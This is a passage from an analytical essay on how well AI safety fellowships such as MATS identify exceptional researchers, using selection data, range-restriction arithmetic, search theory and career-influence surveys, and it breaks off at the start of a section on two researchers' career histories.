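MATS summarises the first column as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. The true figures may well be lower than the table shows, because each comes from only 55 to 67 fellows and a model with many predictors always fits some of the noise. If the skill counts entered the model as three separate predictors, it had five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for the others. The same number of random predictors would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average. The standard correction for this reduces the three results to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

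Explaining a quarter of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, the square root of a quarter. A selector who could predict research output that well from an application form would be doing a useful job. So applications seem to be noisy but have some value, at least for predicting what mentors will think.

Human review of applications also seems to work better than a simple automated count of skills. According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the reviewers' four scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings in cohorts 8 and 9, while counts of skills that a language model extracted from CVs explained 5% and 6%. These results don't cover the fuller automated scoring that MATS used in summer 2026, because MATS hadn't applied it to earlier cohorts and the summer fellows had only just started when the analysis appeared.

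### Why a useful test can look useless among fellows

MATS used the coding test to help decide whom to admit, but among those admitted, scores bore no relation to how well they did. This looks at first like a clear failure, and MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

But a correlation near zero among fellows doesn't show that a test is useless among applicants. MATS selected the fellows partly on their coding scores, so most had scored well, and the remaining differences were too small to predict much (an effect called range restriction).

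Its effect can be large. Suppose that a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and that a programme admits the top 10% by that test alone. Among the people admitted, the correlation falls to about 0.23. If the programme instead adds the test score to an equally useful but unrelated measure and admits the top 10% on the total, the correlation falls to about 0.14. Anyone admitted with a poor test score must have done unusually well on the other measure, so the people with poor test scores perform nearly as well as the rest. If the programme gives the test more weight than it deserves, the correlation can turn negative.

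The three correlations in the table average about −0.09, and with so few fellows, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.23 to +0.06. An accuracy of 0.5 among applicants therefore looks unlikely. A weaker test with an accuracy of 0.3 would produce a correlation of about 0.07 among fellows, close to the upper end of that range. MATS probably gave the test too much weight, but its data don't show whether the test was mediocre or worthless.

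The same problem affects what might otherwise be the best comparison in the set. A research group run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI gave its applicants a five-hour research-engineering test, designed independently of MATS. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the overall application score and results on that test, with a plausible range of −0.17 to +0.26. All 87 test-takers had already passed several rounds of selection, and MATS warns that the correlation would probably be higher among all applicants.

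MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* shows how much it can matter which applicants are compared. An applicant ranked by at least one research group had a higher application score than an unranked applicant 82% of the time in the whole pool, but only 68% of the time among finalists. Some of this drop was inevitable, since applicants with low scores rarely reached the stage where research groups could rank them.

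Nobody supervised the applicants MATS rejected, so these comparisons can't show how many exceptional researchers it missed. But some people who look unpromising on paper do win over researchers who look more closely. MATS let 118 applicants with low scores into the final stage, and research groups ranked 11% of them, compared with about 24% of everyone who got that far. One mentor ran a separate process that included 14 trainees whose applications had scored too low to advance, and eight of them were ranked, mostly through that process. These results don't show whether any of the low scorers were exceptional.

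### What mentors' ratings measure

So far the evidence concerns applications. The search argument also needs supervisors to judge people well, and here the MATS data are less reassuring.

Mentors score four qualities, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in scores in each of four cohorts. If all pairs of qualities are about equally related, this implies a correlation of around 0.5 or 0.6 between any two. For example, mentors who think highly of someone's research execution also tend to think highly of their commitment to AI safety. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which one general impression influences every judgement. Good researchers might also be good in several ways, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

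Average ratings also showed no steady trend across cohorts 6 to 9, staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* The shares of fellows rated 8 or above were 22%, 33%, 25% and 40%, respectively. MATS infers that the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows more than the selection method does. This would support the search argument, because it suggests recruiting from a better or larger pool. But mentors may judge fellows against others they have known, in which case the average would stay near 7 even if every cohort were much better than the last.

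A ten-point scale is also poorly suited to finding outliers. If a typical fellow gets a 7, someone who will do the work of eight ordinary researchers can score at most three points higher, even if their mentor recognises how exceptional they are.

Two judgements of the same MATS fellows' supervised work hardly agreed. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares mentors' ratings with reviewers' scores for a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. It reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The plan scores are also almost uncorrelated with how many papers fellows publish afterwards (−0.04 to +0.04). Some of the disagreement between reviewers and mentors may arise because planning and executing research are different skills, and because the later scoring rules put some weight on how much a project would reduce AI risk. Still,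 if both measures picked up exceptional ability, they should agree more than this.

A high rating from a mentor is one supervisor's opinion after a few months, not a measure of research impact, and it may depend on whether the project suited the fellow. Publications are a little closer to impact. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that its models gave a fellow who later published a higher predicted chance of publishing than a fellow who didn't 72% to 78% of the time. MATS fitted and tested these models on the same small groups, one of which had only 21 people, so they would probably be less accurate for new fellows. Publishing at least one paper is also a modest achievement, and is little evidence that a fellow will be exceptional.

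A better test of the second premise would check whether mentors' ratings predict what fellows achieve over the next several years, and whether they do so better than the fellows' applications. This would address the premise directly, unlike a comparison of applications with ratings. MATS has ratings for cohorts 6 to 9 and a record of alumni publications and citations, so it could start now. The results would be rough, because the newest of those cohorts has had little time to publish.

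### Early signs of ability in science

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 people who competed as school students in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16 out of 42. Each additional point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A difference of 11 points, or one standard deviation, compounds to about a third more publications and 60% more citations.

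The differences were larger for rare achievements. An Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

All of these contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, yet their scores still predicted what they did decades later. The results are clearer than those from MATS partly because the sample included far more people, and partly because national federations picked their teams through other competitions. Nobody had to do well on the Olympiad itself to be included, so the scores still varied widely.

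80,000 Hours counts the Olympiad results among the clearest evidence that outsized scientific output is partly predictable, and concludes that employers in such fields should invest heavily in advertising and selection. The same evidence can also be used against the search argument. Olympiad medallists' names are public, so a recruiter could write to all of them for less than the cost of one fellowship. If ability in AI safety could be identified as early and as cheaply, the field would need direct outreach more than a wide intake.

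Contest results probably aren't enough to identify exceptional researchers. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants must find them within hours and without help, while researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving. Agarwal and Gaule also stress that some people excel at research without doing well in contests or become interested in mathematics only later. A wider intake might find these people, but a study of contestants can't show how many there are.

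Research records are another possible sign of ability. In the physics model by Sinatra and colleagues, Q stands for a scientist's constant ability factor. *Author Impact* (2020), a survey of methods for measuring researchers, gives the formula for estimating it:

Q = exp(average log citations of the scientist's papers − average log luck)

Sinatra and colleagues found that Q predicts a scientist's later impact, but also that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers. If someone writes 50 papers in a career, there is a 6% chance that the most-cited one is among the first three. The lack of a hit is therefore almost no evidence that a junior researcher lacks ability.

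The model also gives a rough idea of how much work a selector needs to see. Its top shares of ability and luck imply spreads of about 0.46 for ability and 0.97 for luck. The correlation between estimated and true ability after *n* papers is then

*r* = √[0.46²*n* / (0.46²*n* + 0.97²)]

This is 0.43 after one paper, 0.63 after three and 0.83 after ten. So one paper is a weak basis for judgement, but a few are considerably better.

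These figures don't apply directly to fellowships. They are based on citations that accumulated over years, while a mentor has to form a view within months. But mentors see much that citations don't show, such as how someone reacts when an experiment fails. The sample of physicists also excludes everyone who gave up early.

Q may also be something other than talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of the references they find there. Papers that already have citations get copied more often, so some become famous by chance. The original model can't explain why certain scientists have so many highly cited papers, but the article shows that an updated version can. If that explanation is right, early citations might still predict later ones, but they would be much less help in finding people who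 make larger contributions.

### How long a trial has to be

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire. One complaint was that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and doesn't say how many people made the complaint. But the complaint matches what MATS wrote in 2023 about finding it hard to tell promising researchers apart after two months.

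Close supervision may be a difficulty as well as programme length. A fellow who works on a problem the mentor chose, with weekly help from the mentor, has few chances to show independence. Six months of this could reveal less about research taste than one month in which the fellow picks the problem. Yet employers increasingly want research taste. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments.

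Some of the same organisations suggested four-week work trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. This need not contradict the complaint about three months. Four weeks may be enough to find out whether someone writes sound code and gets on with a particular team, even if it is far too short to find out whether they can set a research agenda. This is a problem for the search argument, because the people the search is most meant to find are mainly those who can set an agenda, and a short trial is likely to favour good coders who fit the team.

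Employers get round this partly by relying on people who already know the candidate. According to MATS, the strongest hiring signal is having worked with the candidate, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague who has. General academic references carry little weight with employers, because professors describe so many students as brilliant. MATS's interviewees wanted mentors to write structured assessments covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Mentors' existing ratings are closely correlated, so four separate scores might again reflect a single impression. Employers would probably learn more if mentors compared a fellow with named past colleagues, or described a decision the fellow made without help.

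A programme could also combine short and long trials by taking many people for a month and keeping the most promising for six months or more. That would suit the search argument if the first month reliably removed only weak candidates, but it would also remove exceptional researchers who start slowly or are poorly matched with their mentor. A programme could find out how often this happens by giving a few of the people it was about to turn away a second month with a different mentor who hadn't seen the first mentor's assessment.

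## How much a larger intake improves the search

A programme can widen its search by attracting more applicants or by adding trial places. Extra applicants add little work, but they help only if selectors can identify the good ones from their applications. Extra trial places help even when selectors can't, but each one requires weeks or months of supervision.

### More applicants for the same places

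Suppose again that output is log-normal with spread σ and that selectors' scores have accuracy *r*. A programme admits the share *p* of applicants with the highest scores, and *z* is the score they have to beat, in standard deviations above the average. The previous section's formula for the top 1%, with *z* in place of 2.326, gives the share of the pool's output that comes from these people. Dividing it by *p* gives their average output as a multiple of the average applicant's:

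average output of those admitted = Φ(*r*σ − *z*) / *p*

In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of its applicants. If twice as many people of the same quality had applied for the same places, that share would have been 2.85%, and *z* would have risen from 1.58 to 1.90. With σ = 1, the average output of those admitted changes as follows.

| Selection accuracy *r* | Admitting 5.7% | Admitting 2.85% | Gain |
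|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.55 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2.46 | 2.82 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 24% |

Doubling the applicants raises the average score of those admitted by 0.28 standard deviations, whatever the accuracy. Only a fraction *r* of that rise, where *r* is the accuracy, carries over to the logarithm of output. At an accuracy of 0.2, the logarithm rises by 0.056, so output rises by about 6%. At an accuracy of zero, the programme would be choosing at random, and doubling the applicants would not raise expected output.

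So a flood of applications helps least when the search argument's second premise is true and selectors judge people badly on paper.

Better selection improves the search far more than a bigger pool does. If MATS raised its accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 and kept the same applicants, the average output of its fellows would rise by two thirds. With accuracy still at 0.2, it would need nearly ten thousand times as many applicants, or about 20 million people, to get the same improvement.

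A heavier tail makes extra applicants more useful. The formula depends only on the product of *r* and σ. At an accuracy of 0.5, the gain is 30% when σ is 2 and 13% when σ is 0.87, the value for physicists' citations.

The MATS data suggest that application scores predict mentors' ratings with an accuracy between 0 and 0.5. But the formula also assumes that scores are as informative at the top of the range as in the middle, and MATS doubts this. It concludes that application scores can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking people finely within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". If that is right, doubling the number of applicants would gain nothing, because MATS already admits far fewer than a fifth of them and would be choosing more or less at random from the top fifth in either case.

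The number of applications also overstates the number of new people. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. A second application still gives selectors a chance to correct an earlier mistake.

Even a 6% gain may be worthwhile if it takes only a day or two of each extra applicant's time, but it is much less worthwhile if many of them first spend months preparing.

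### More trial places

Suppose a programme tries 200 people instead of 100, and a trial reveals exactly how good each person is. The table gives the median output of the best person found, for three distributions of output. The Pareto distribution is a power law. With an exponent of 2, the share of people who produce more than a given amount falls to a quarter each time that amount doubles.

| Distribution | Best of 100 | Best of 200 | Gain |
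|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 2.46 | 2.70 | 10% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 (multiple of the median person) | 11.7 | 14.9 | 27% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 (multiple of the median person) | 8.5 | 12.0 | 41% |

The figure for the normal distribution overstates the gain in output, because it measures distance above the mean. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, the best person's output rises from 1.49 to 1.54 times the average, a gain of only 3%.

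The cost of the trials doubles in every row. A gain of 27% or 41% can justify that cost if the best person's work is valuable enough, but the returns diminish even with a heavy tail. In the log-normal case, the best of the first hundred people does the work of about 7.1 average entrants. Adding a second hundred people raises that figure by 1.9, and adding two hundred more raises it by about 1.1 per hundred.

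Inaccurate trials reduce the gain further. If a trial's accuracy is 0.5, doubling the number of places raises the expected output of the person who looks best by about 13% in the log-normal case, about half the gain from a perfect trial.

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) uses a spreadsheet of randomly drawn imaginary applicants to examine the same problem from an employer's side. With a normal distribution, the gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks as the pool grows and levels out at around 0.3 standard deviations. With the log-normal distribution it used, the gap widens, so the top applicant becomes harder to replace as more people apply. The gap stays roughly constant when the log-normal's σ is 0.4 and widens when σ is higher. If researchers differ as much as physicists do in citations, their σ is well above 0.4, and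 the best applicant's lead grows with the pool.

This is good support for an employer who wants one outstanding person, but it is much less relevant to the last few people in a large cohort. In the same log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth- and eleventh-best applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. A programme that admits more than a hundred people will therefore struggle to tell its last fellow from the first person it turned away, and will lose little by choosing wrongly.

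However, the field has more than one job to fill, so looking only at the best person understates what extra trials achieve. Suppose it has 20 posts and gives them to the people who look best after a trial with an accuracy of 0.7. The formula for applicants also works here, with the trial in place of the application. If 100 people have trials, those who get the posts produce on average 2.2 times as much as the average entrant. With 200 trials, they produce 2.8 times as much. Over 20 posts, the extra 100 trials add the work of about 12 average entrants, compared with 1.9 for the best person alone.

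### When newcomers differ from earlier recruits

All these calculations assume that the people a wider pipeline adds are like those it already had. 80,000 Hours calls this assumption questionable and isn't sure which way it errs. The people best suited to a job may apply first, in which case later applicants would be weaker. But 80,000 Hours has often found that the best candidates need strong encouragement to apply, because they are busy or underrate themselves.

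The size of the gain depends heavily on how the added people compare with the original group. The next table starts with 100 people whose output is log-normal with σ = 1, and adds another 100 whose typical output or spread may differ.

| Median newcomer's output, relative to earlier recruits | Newcomers' spread σ | Gain in the best person's output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 27% |
| 61% | 1 | 7% |
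| 37% | 1 | 1% |
| 61% | 1.19 | 27% |
| 61% | 1.5 | 118% |

If the typical newcomer produces 61% as much as the typical earlier recruit, three quarters of the gain disappears. At 37%, almost all of it disappears, and the programme gains very little from the hundred trials it paid for. But a modest increase in the newcomers' spread, from 1 to 1.19, restores the whole gain, even though the average newcomer is still clearly worse than the average earlier recruit.

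A fall in the average quality of applicants doesn't refute the search argument, which depends on how many newcomers are better than the best people the programme already had. The average is a poor guide to that number. This also makes the argument hard to refute, since its defenders can always suppose that an unfamiliar group varies widely in ability. Newcomers may vary less than expected. 80,000 Hours points out that people who would be especially bad at a job rarely apply for it, and that the most able are often looking for something more senior.

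### When to stop searching

Another trial will eventually cost more than it can be expected to add, no matter how heavy the tail is. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives the classic rule for finding that point. Weitzman imagines a set of closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. Opening a box takes money and sometimes time. The searcher can stop whenever she likes, but keeps only the best reward she has found.

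Weitzman gives every box a reservation price, the value of a sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening a box takes no time, its reservation price *R* is the solution of

cost of opening the box = average of max(reward − *R*, 0)

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds *R*, counting zero whenever it falls short. The searcher should next open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop once her best reward is higher than the reservation price of every box still closed. If the boxes are all alike, she keeps opening them until she finds a reward above their shared reservation price.

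For a fellowship, each trial is a box and the reward is the work a person would do in a job. Suppose that output is log-normal with σ = 1, and that a trial uses resources worth half a year of an average candidate's research, counting the fellow's time, the mentor's time and money. The answer depends on how long the chosen person's work will matter and how accurate the trial is.

| Years the work matters | Accuracy of the trial | Stop at someone expected to do the work of | Average number of trials per post |
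|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.8 average candidates | 52 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.4 average candidates | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.2 average candidates | 10 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 average candidates | 5 |

A search can therefore be efficient even if it places only one in twenty of the people it tries, which supports the search argument without requiring an extreme tail. But the right amount of searching falls quickly if trials are inaccurate or if AI will soon automate the work, and both seem fairly likely in AI safety. The half-year figure also leaves out anything that other people lose, and including those losses would shorten the search further.

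Under Weitzman's rule, the reservation price depends only on the chance of rewards above it and the size of those rewards. This suits programmes with unusual recruits, because it doesn't matter how badly the disappointing candidates turn out, provided they can leave without doing any damage.

Long shots can therefore be worth trying early. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long and has only a one-in-five chance of working, in which case it saves 240. After allowing for interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet starting with omega is worth slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 against 55.9), because the company can fall back on alpha if omega fails. Omega also has the higher reservation price, at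 about 58 against 56 for alpha.

But Weitzman points out that the company should choose alpha if it can develop only one of the two. Long shots are attractive to a searcher who can keep looking. A programme with a hard limit on mentors' time is more like the company that gets one attempt, and may do better with safer candidates. A fixed deadline has a similar effect, which matters if human safety researchers have only a few years left to contribute much.

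Several of the rule's other assumptions don't hold for fellowships. Programmes try a whole cohort at once, so they can't stop as soon as they find a brilliant fellow. Fellows also take other jobs, so a programme's second choice may no longer be available a year later. The boxes aren't independent either, because a programme that tries ten physicists learns something about the eleventh. Weitzman thinks it plausible that a box is more worth opening when it also gives information about other boxes. This would favour trying a few people from an unfamiliar background before recruiting hundreds of them.

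### Why employers try too few newcomers

Weitzman's searcher keeps whatever she finds, but a worker who turns out to be exceptional can leave an employer for a rival. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) models this problem and gives the strongest economic support for the idea that a field should try out many people who will later leave it.

The model applies to industries where a person's talent becomes apparent only once they do the job, and is then visible to everyone. Hiring a newcomer is therefore risky. If the newcomer turns out to be a star, other employers bid up the star's pay until the original employer gains nothing from the discovery. If not, the original employer has still paid for the attempt.

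Two arrangements could solve this. Workers could sign long contracts at a fixed wage, so that an employer who discovers a star keeps some of the value. Or newcomers could pay for their own trials, which would be a reasonable investment for anyone with a chance of becoming a star. In Terviö's model neither is possible, because workers can't commit to staying and can't afford to cover the cost of production while they learn whether they are any good.

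Employers then judge newcomers and experienced workers only by what they are likely to produce now. They compete for experienced workers who are slightly better than the average newcomer, and who therefore stay in jobs that newcomers could have used to show their talent. The industry ends up with too many mediocre workers, and its stars are scarce and expensive partly because few people had the chance to become stars.

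A small example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose that a career lasts ten years. One newcomer in ten is a star who produces 5 units a year, four produce 1, and the other five produce nothing. The average newcomer produces 0.9, so an employer who can't keep the value of a star prefers someone known to produce 1 over a newcomer. If employers keep everyone who produces at least 1, half of newcomers leave after the first year and average output per job is 1.6 units a year. If they keep only the stars, 90% of newcomers leave after the first year and average output rises to 2.8.

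There is some evidence for the mechanism, but the measured effect is much smaller. In *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022) used four decades of performance data to estimate how good experienced football managers were when a new club hired them. More than a fifth were worse than the average recent newcomer, and around 40% were below the standard that would maximize average ability in the long run. But replacing that 40% with newcomers would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

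If a similar gain applied to researchers whose output is log-normal with σ = 1, their typical output would rise by about 10%. That gain would be well worth having, but it is far below the 74% in the example. Football clubs also have an easier task in one respect, because they learn within months whether their teams are winning.

### Does the model fit fellowships that charities pay for?

In Terviö's model, employers hold back from trying out new workers because someone else will profit from the talent they discover. A charity that funds AI safety research has less reason to hold back, because it wants the research to happen and loses nothing if a fellow it paid for goes to work at a different safety organisation. It does lose if the fellow goes on to make AI more capable, so it still has some reason to worry about losing people to richer employers.

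The model is therefore a good argument for subsidising some trial places, because organisations acting alone would probably offer too few, but it is a weaker argument for subsidising more now. Terviö compares a market without subsidies to an ideal one, and AI safety has had large subsidies for years. Those subsidies may have already corrected the shortage or paid for too many trials, and the model alone can't be used to tell which.

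The assumption that talent becomes public doesn't fit perfectly either. Edward Lazear's *Hiring Risky Workers* makes the related argument that employers value uncertain recruits because they can keep the good ones and dismiss the rest. Lazear adds that this works only if the first employer has some advantage over its rivals, such as private information about the worker. Mentors have such information about their fellows, so a research group that mentors fellows and later hires the best of them keeps part of the benefit. It would therefore have some reason to run trials even without a charity's help.

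Newcomers can sometimes pay for their own trials. In Ahmed's experiments on an online freelancing market, lower wage offers significantly improved novices' chances of being hired. Telling 481 novices how employers respond to wage offers and how well they had performed made them more willing to lower their wages, and this effect came mainly from the most able novices. Committed entrants in AI safety do something similar when they live on savings while they study. This lets the field run more trials than its funders pay for, but it selects for savings as well as talent. A stipend like the one MATS pays removes some of that bias once people are admitted, but it doesn't cover the months before.

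Other remedies exist in theory. Terviö pointed to long-term contracts, and *Superstars and mediocrities* (d'Andria, 2018) extended the model to show how income tax could help where such contracts aren't feasible. For a field funded largely by donations, paying for trials directly is much simpler than either.

A bigger difference is that newcomers in Terviö's model do the actual job, so the employer gets a year of slightly below-average work from each trial. A fellow takes up an experienced researcher's time and may produce little that the mentor couldn't have done alone, so a failed fellowship loses more work than a failed trial in the model. The model's gain also comes from newcomers replacing mediocre people in existing jobs. If safety organisations keep nearly everyone they hire, a fellowship can find an exceptional researcher when no job is open.

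Terviö also assumes that there are always more newcomers as good as the last ones. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, lecture slides for MIT economics students, Autor (2026) asks how much talent is scarce because it goes undiscovered and how much because so little of it exists. If little talent remains among the people a programme can reach, more trials mostly bring in weaker candidates, and the gain shrinks as the earlier table shows.

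Finally, Terviö's model supports trying more people, where a trial shows both the newcomer and everyone else how good the newcomer is. Rejecting someone based on an application form doesn't do this. A committed entrant who prepares for six months and never gets a trial place has put in much of the time and effort the search requires, but their ability remains untested.

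## Whether exceptional researchers would have come without broad recruitment

An exceptional researcher supports the search argument only if that person would have stayed away, come later or done less if the pipeline had been narrower.

Suppose a wide pipeline brings in ten exceptional researchers whose work will matter for ten years. Seven would have come at the same time anyway, two would have come a year later, and one would have spent those years in finance. Someone counting from the pipeline's records would get 100 years of exceptional research, but the pipeline added only 12. If AI takes over the work after three years, the pipeline added five years out of 30. A shorter horizon therefore makes the search less valuable, but makes bringing people in sooner a larger share of that value.

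### Ngo's case for recruiting only the best

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the original curriculum for BlueDot's introductory course, now thinks mass recruitment is a mistake. He used to doubt that impact was heavy-tailed and suspected that the people who took AI risk seriously before academics did had been lucky, but he now believes they were good. He therefore sees little point in recruiting a lot of people and hoping something comes of it, and he tries to aim his outreach at the very best. In his view, people who need a softened message or social proof (signs that others already take the idea seriously) seldom turn out to think clearly about AI risk.

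80,000 Hours starts from the same premise, that a few researchers contribute far more than the rest, and concludes that the field should recruit more. The disagreement is largely about who would join the field without being recruited.

Ngo made this argument around the end of 2025, judging by a reply that quotes GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released that November. He was therefore writing before applications jumped in 2026, about a pipeline that was already large but much smaller than today's.

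Several readers agreed with him. One said that none of the later arrivals whose work they most admired had needed outreach. Another thought that the best people naturally come across the online communities where AI risk is discussed, and that good research is the best way to attract them. These impressions are based only on people who did come, so they leave out anyone brilliant who never heard of the field or who heard of it and chose other work.

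Ngo's own career doesn't fit his rule very well. He says he needed a lot of social proof before he got involved, and that he improved his thinking by spending time around world-class people, which he regards as luck that would be hard to repeat. He has also argued that funders struggle to tell who will do good research, and even which past research was good. If so, recruiters will find it hard to target only the very best people.

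### Were the early arrivals good or lucky?

Ngo's main evidence is that a disproportionate share of the field's best thinkers arrived early. He finds that many of his most insightful conversations are with people who joined before about 2015, when the field became more professional and began trying to grow.

But early arrivals have had ten more years to develop their ideas. They also invented many of the concepts the field still uses, so they would probably handle those concepts better than equally able newcomers. Ngo considers this explanation. He also wonders whether effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, changed the kind of person AI safety attracts, so that people capable of founding a field now go elsewhere. Another participant guessed that original thinkers struggle to be heard, or drift towards mainstream views because those views bring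 money and status. If either is right, a wide pipeline could lose exceptional people as well as find them, though nobody in the discussion offered data on this.

One participant suspected that luck and friendship explained early arrival in AI safety better than insight did. About a dozen people who were at the participant's college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in the field, far more than from other colleges at the same university. If the colleges take similar students, the most likely explanation is that friends influenced each other. This weakens the case for treating early arrival as a sign of unusual judgement. It also supports the search argument's third premise, because some of the dozen would presumably have chosen other careers if they had gone to a different college. But the participant doesn't claim that any of them is exceptional, and friends may have recruited each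 other without any large programme.

The essay *Playing in the dark* questions more generally whether results reveal skill. It compares efforts to make AI go well to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and recommends spreading effort over many bets, including some that look second-best. If the comparison holds, Ngo can't infer much from anyone's record. But supervisors would also have trouble recognising an exceptional researcher, so defenders of a wide search who use this argument would weaken their own case.

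### Spreading ideas without recruiting more entrants

In a more practical reply to Ngo, one writer accepted most of his premises, agreeing that a few people make most of the progress on hard problems and that nobody should water down the message. But the writer argued that filtering people takes a lot of resources and is prone to error, while spreading ideas widely can take few. If the right ideas don't circulate widely, even very able people may never encounter them.

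In 2022 and 2023 the writer held about eight retreats at their house for around 60 people, and judged that only two had a good enough grasp of the core ideas about aligning AI. That was one organiser's standard, and someone who understands the core ideas can't necessarily improve on them. Still, a recruiter would have needed to be very accurate to pick those two out of the 60 in advance.

This is a good defence of books, essays and videos, which take a few hours of each person's time, but a weaker defence of encouraging thousands of people to prepare for research careers. A field can introduce many people to its ideas while urging only a few to change jobs.

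Interested people may also stay away because they assume others are already handling the problem. Another participant had worried about AI takeover since reading a science fiction novel in 1994, but went into applied cryptography because they believed plenty of smarter people would work on AI safety. An essay or a conversation that corrected this belief might have brought them into the field earlier.

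### When a crowd makes selection harder

Ryan Kidd of MATS defends wide outreach in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He writes that most smart people are outside AI safety, so outreach seems critical for producing new research directions. If outreach also attracts many weak candidates, funders and the more advanced programmes can keep their standards high.

A critic with long experience assessing grants replied that filtering doesn't work that well, because people who believe the field owes them a place learn to look like good candidates, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. Kidd answered that MATS faced little such pressure and that its standard had risen with every cohort. Its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic pointed out that the rate would also be expected to fall if more people were trying to game the process.

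Kidd also said that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased, but MATS's later analysis found no steady rise in mentors' ratings between cohorts 6 and 9. The critic thought that the median fellow had become worse and that half of the fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputed that figure but agreed that more mentors now look mainly for skill in carrying out research, usually in machine learning. They therefore disagree partly about what an exceptional researcher would be good at.

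A small loss of selection accuracy would be enough to cancel the benefit of a larger pool. In the earlier example, doubling the number of applicants raised fellows' average output by 15% at an accuracy of 0.5. That gain disappears if the larger pool also lowers accuracy to 0.43.

AI-written applications make such a fall plausible. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study of people trying to enter the field and organisations that might hire them, reports CVs tailored so closely to the job that they could not be genuine. One recruiter found that some applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

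### What people in the field say influenced them

The best-known data on how people entered the field come from Coefficient Giving. In 2023 its capacity-building team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their current careers, without suggesting any answers. According to Asya Bergal's account in Multiplier, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

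| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and reasoning | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

These results make it hard to believe that the pipeline has no effect. People often credited a student group or a careers organisation, even though they could have credited their partner or their own curiosity, as some did.

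The 60% figure is probably too high for the whole field. Bergal notes that her team found some respondents through organisations it was funding, and that people may have had those organisations in mind because the funder was asking the questions. For example, suppose 40% of people in the field would name a funded programme. If half the sample came through such programmes and 80% of that half named one, the survey result would be 60% even if the other half were representative of the field. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

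An influence can also be important without being necessary. Someone may list a student group because it introduced them to AI safety, because it brought them in six months sooner, or because they made their closest friends there. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that being around people in Oxford who thought about AI safety may have led her to take it seriously about six months earlier. Six months is a little over 1% of a forty-year career, but 17% of the time left if automation is three years away.

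The survey mostly covers what programmes did between 2020 and 2022, when the pipeline was much smaller. The counts for MATS and the online course may be low because both were so new. The headline figure is therefore mainly evidence for student groups, careers advice and conferences, and provides little evidence on whether a fellowship needs thousands of applicants.

The survey also leaves out people the programmes recruited who then left the field, and people the programmes put off. It therefore can't show how many recruits it took to produce each person who stayed. And since every respondent counts equally, the 60% could be the same whether recruitment brought in the best researchers or only average ones.

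### How Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda came to AI safety

Bergal adds nine career histories, which she admits she chose partly to illustrate her case. Two are especially useful here because they describe people who have clearly achieved a lot in research.

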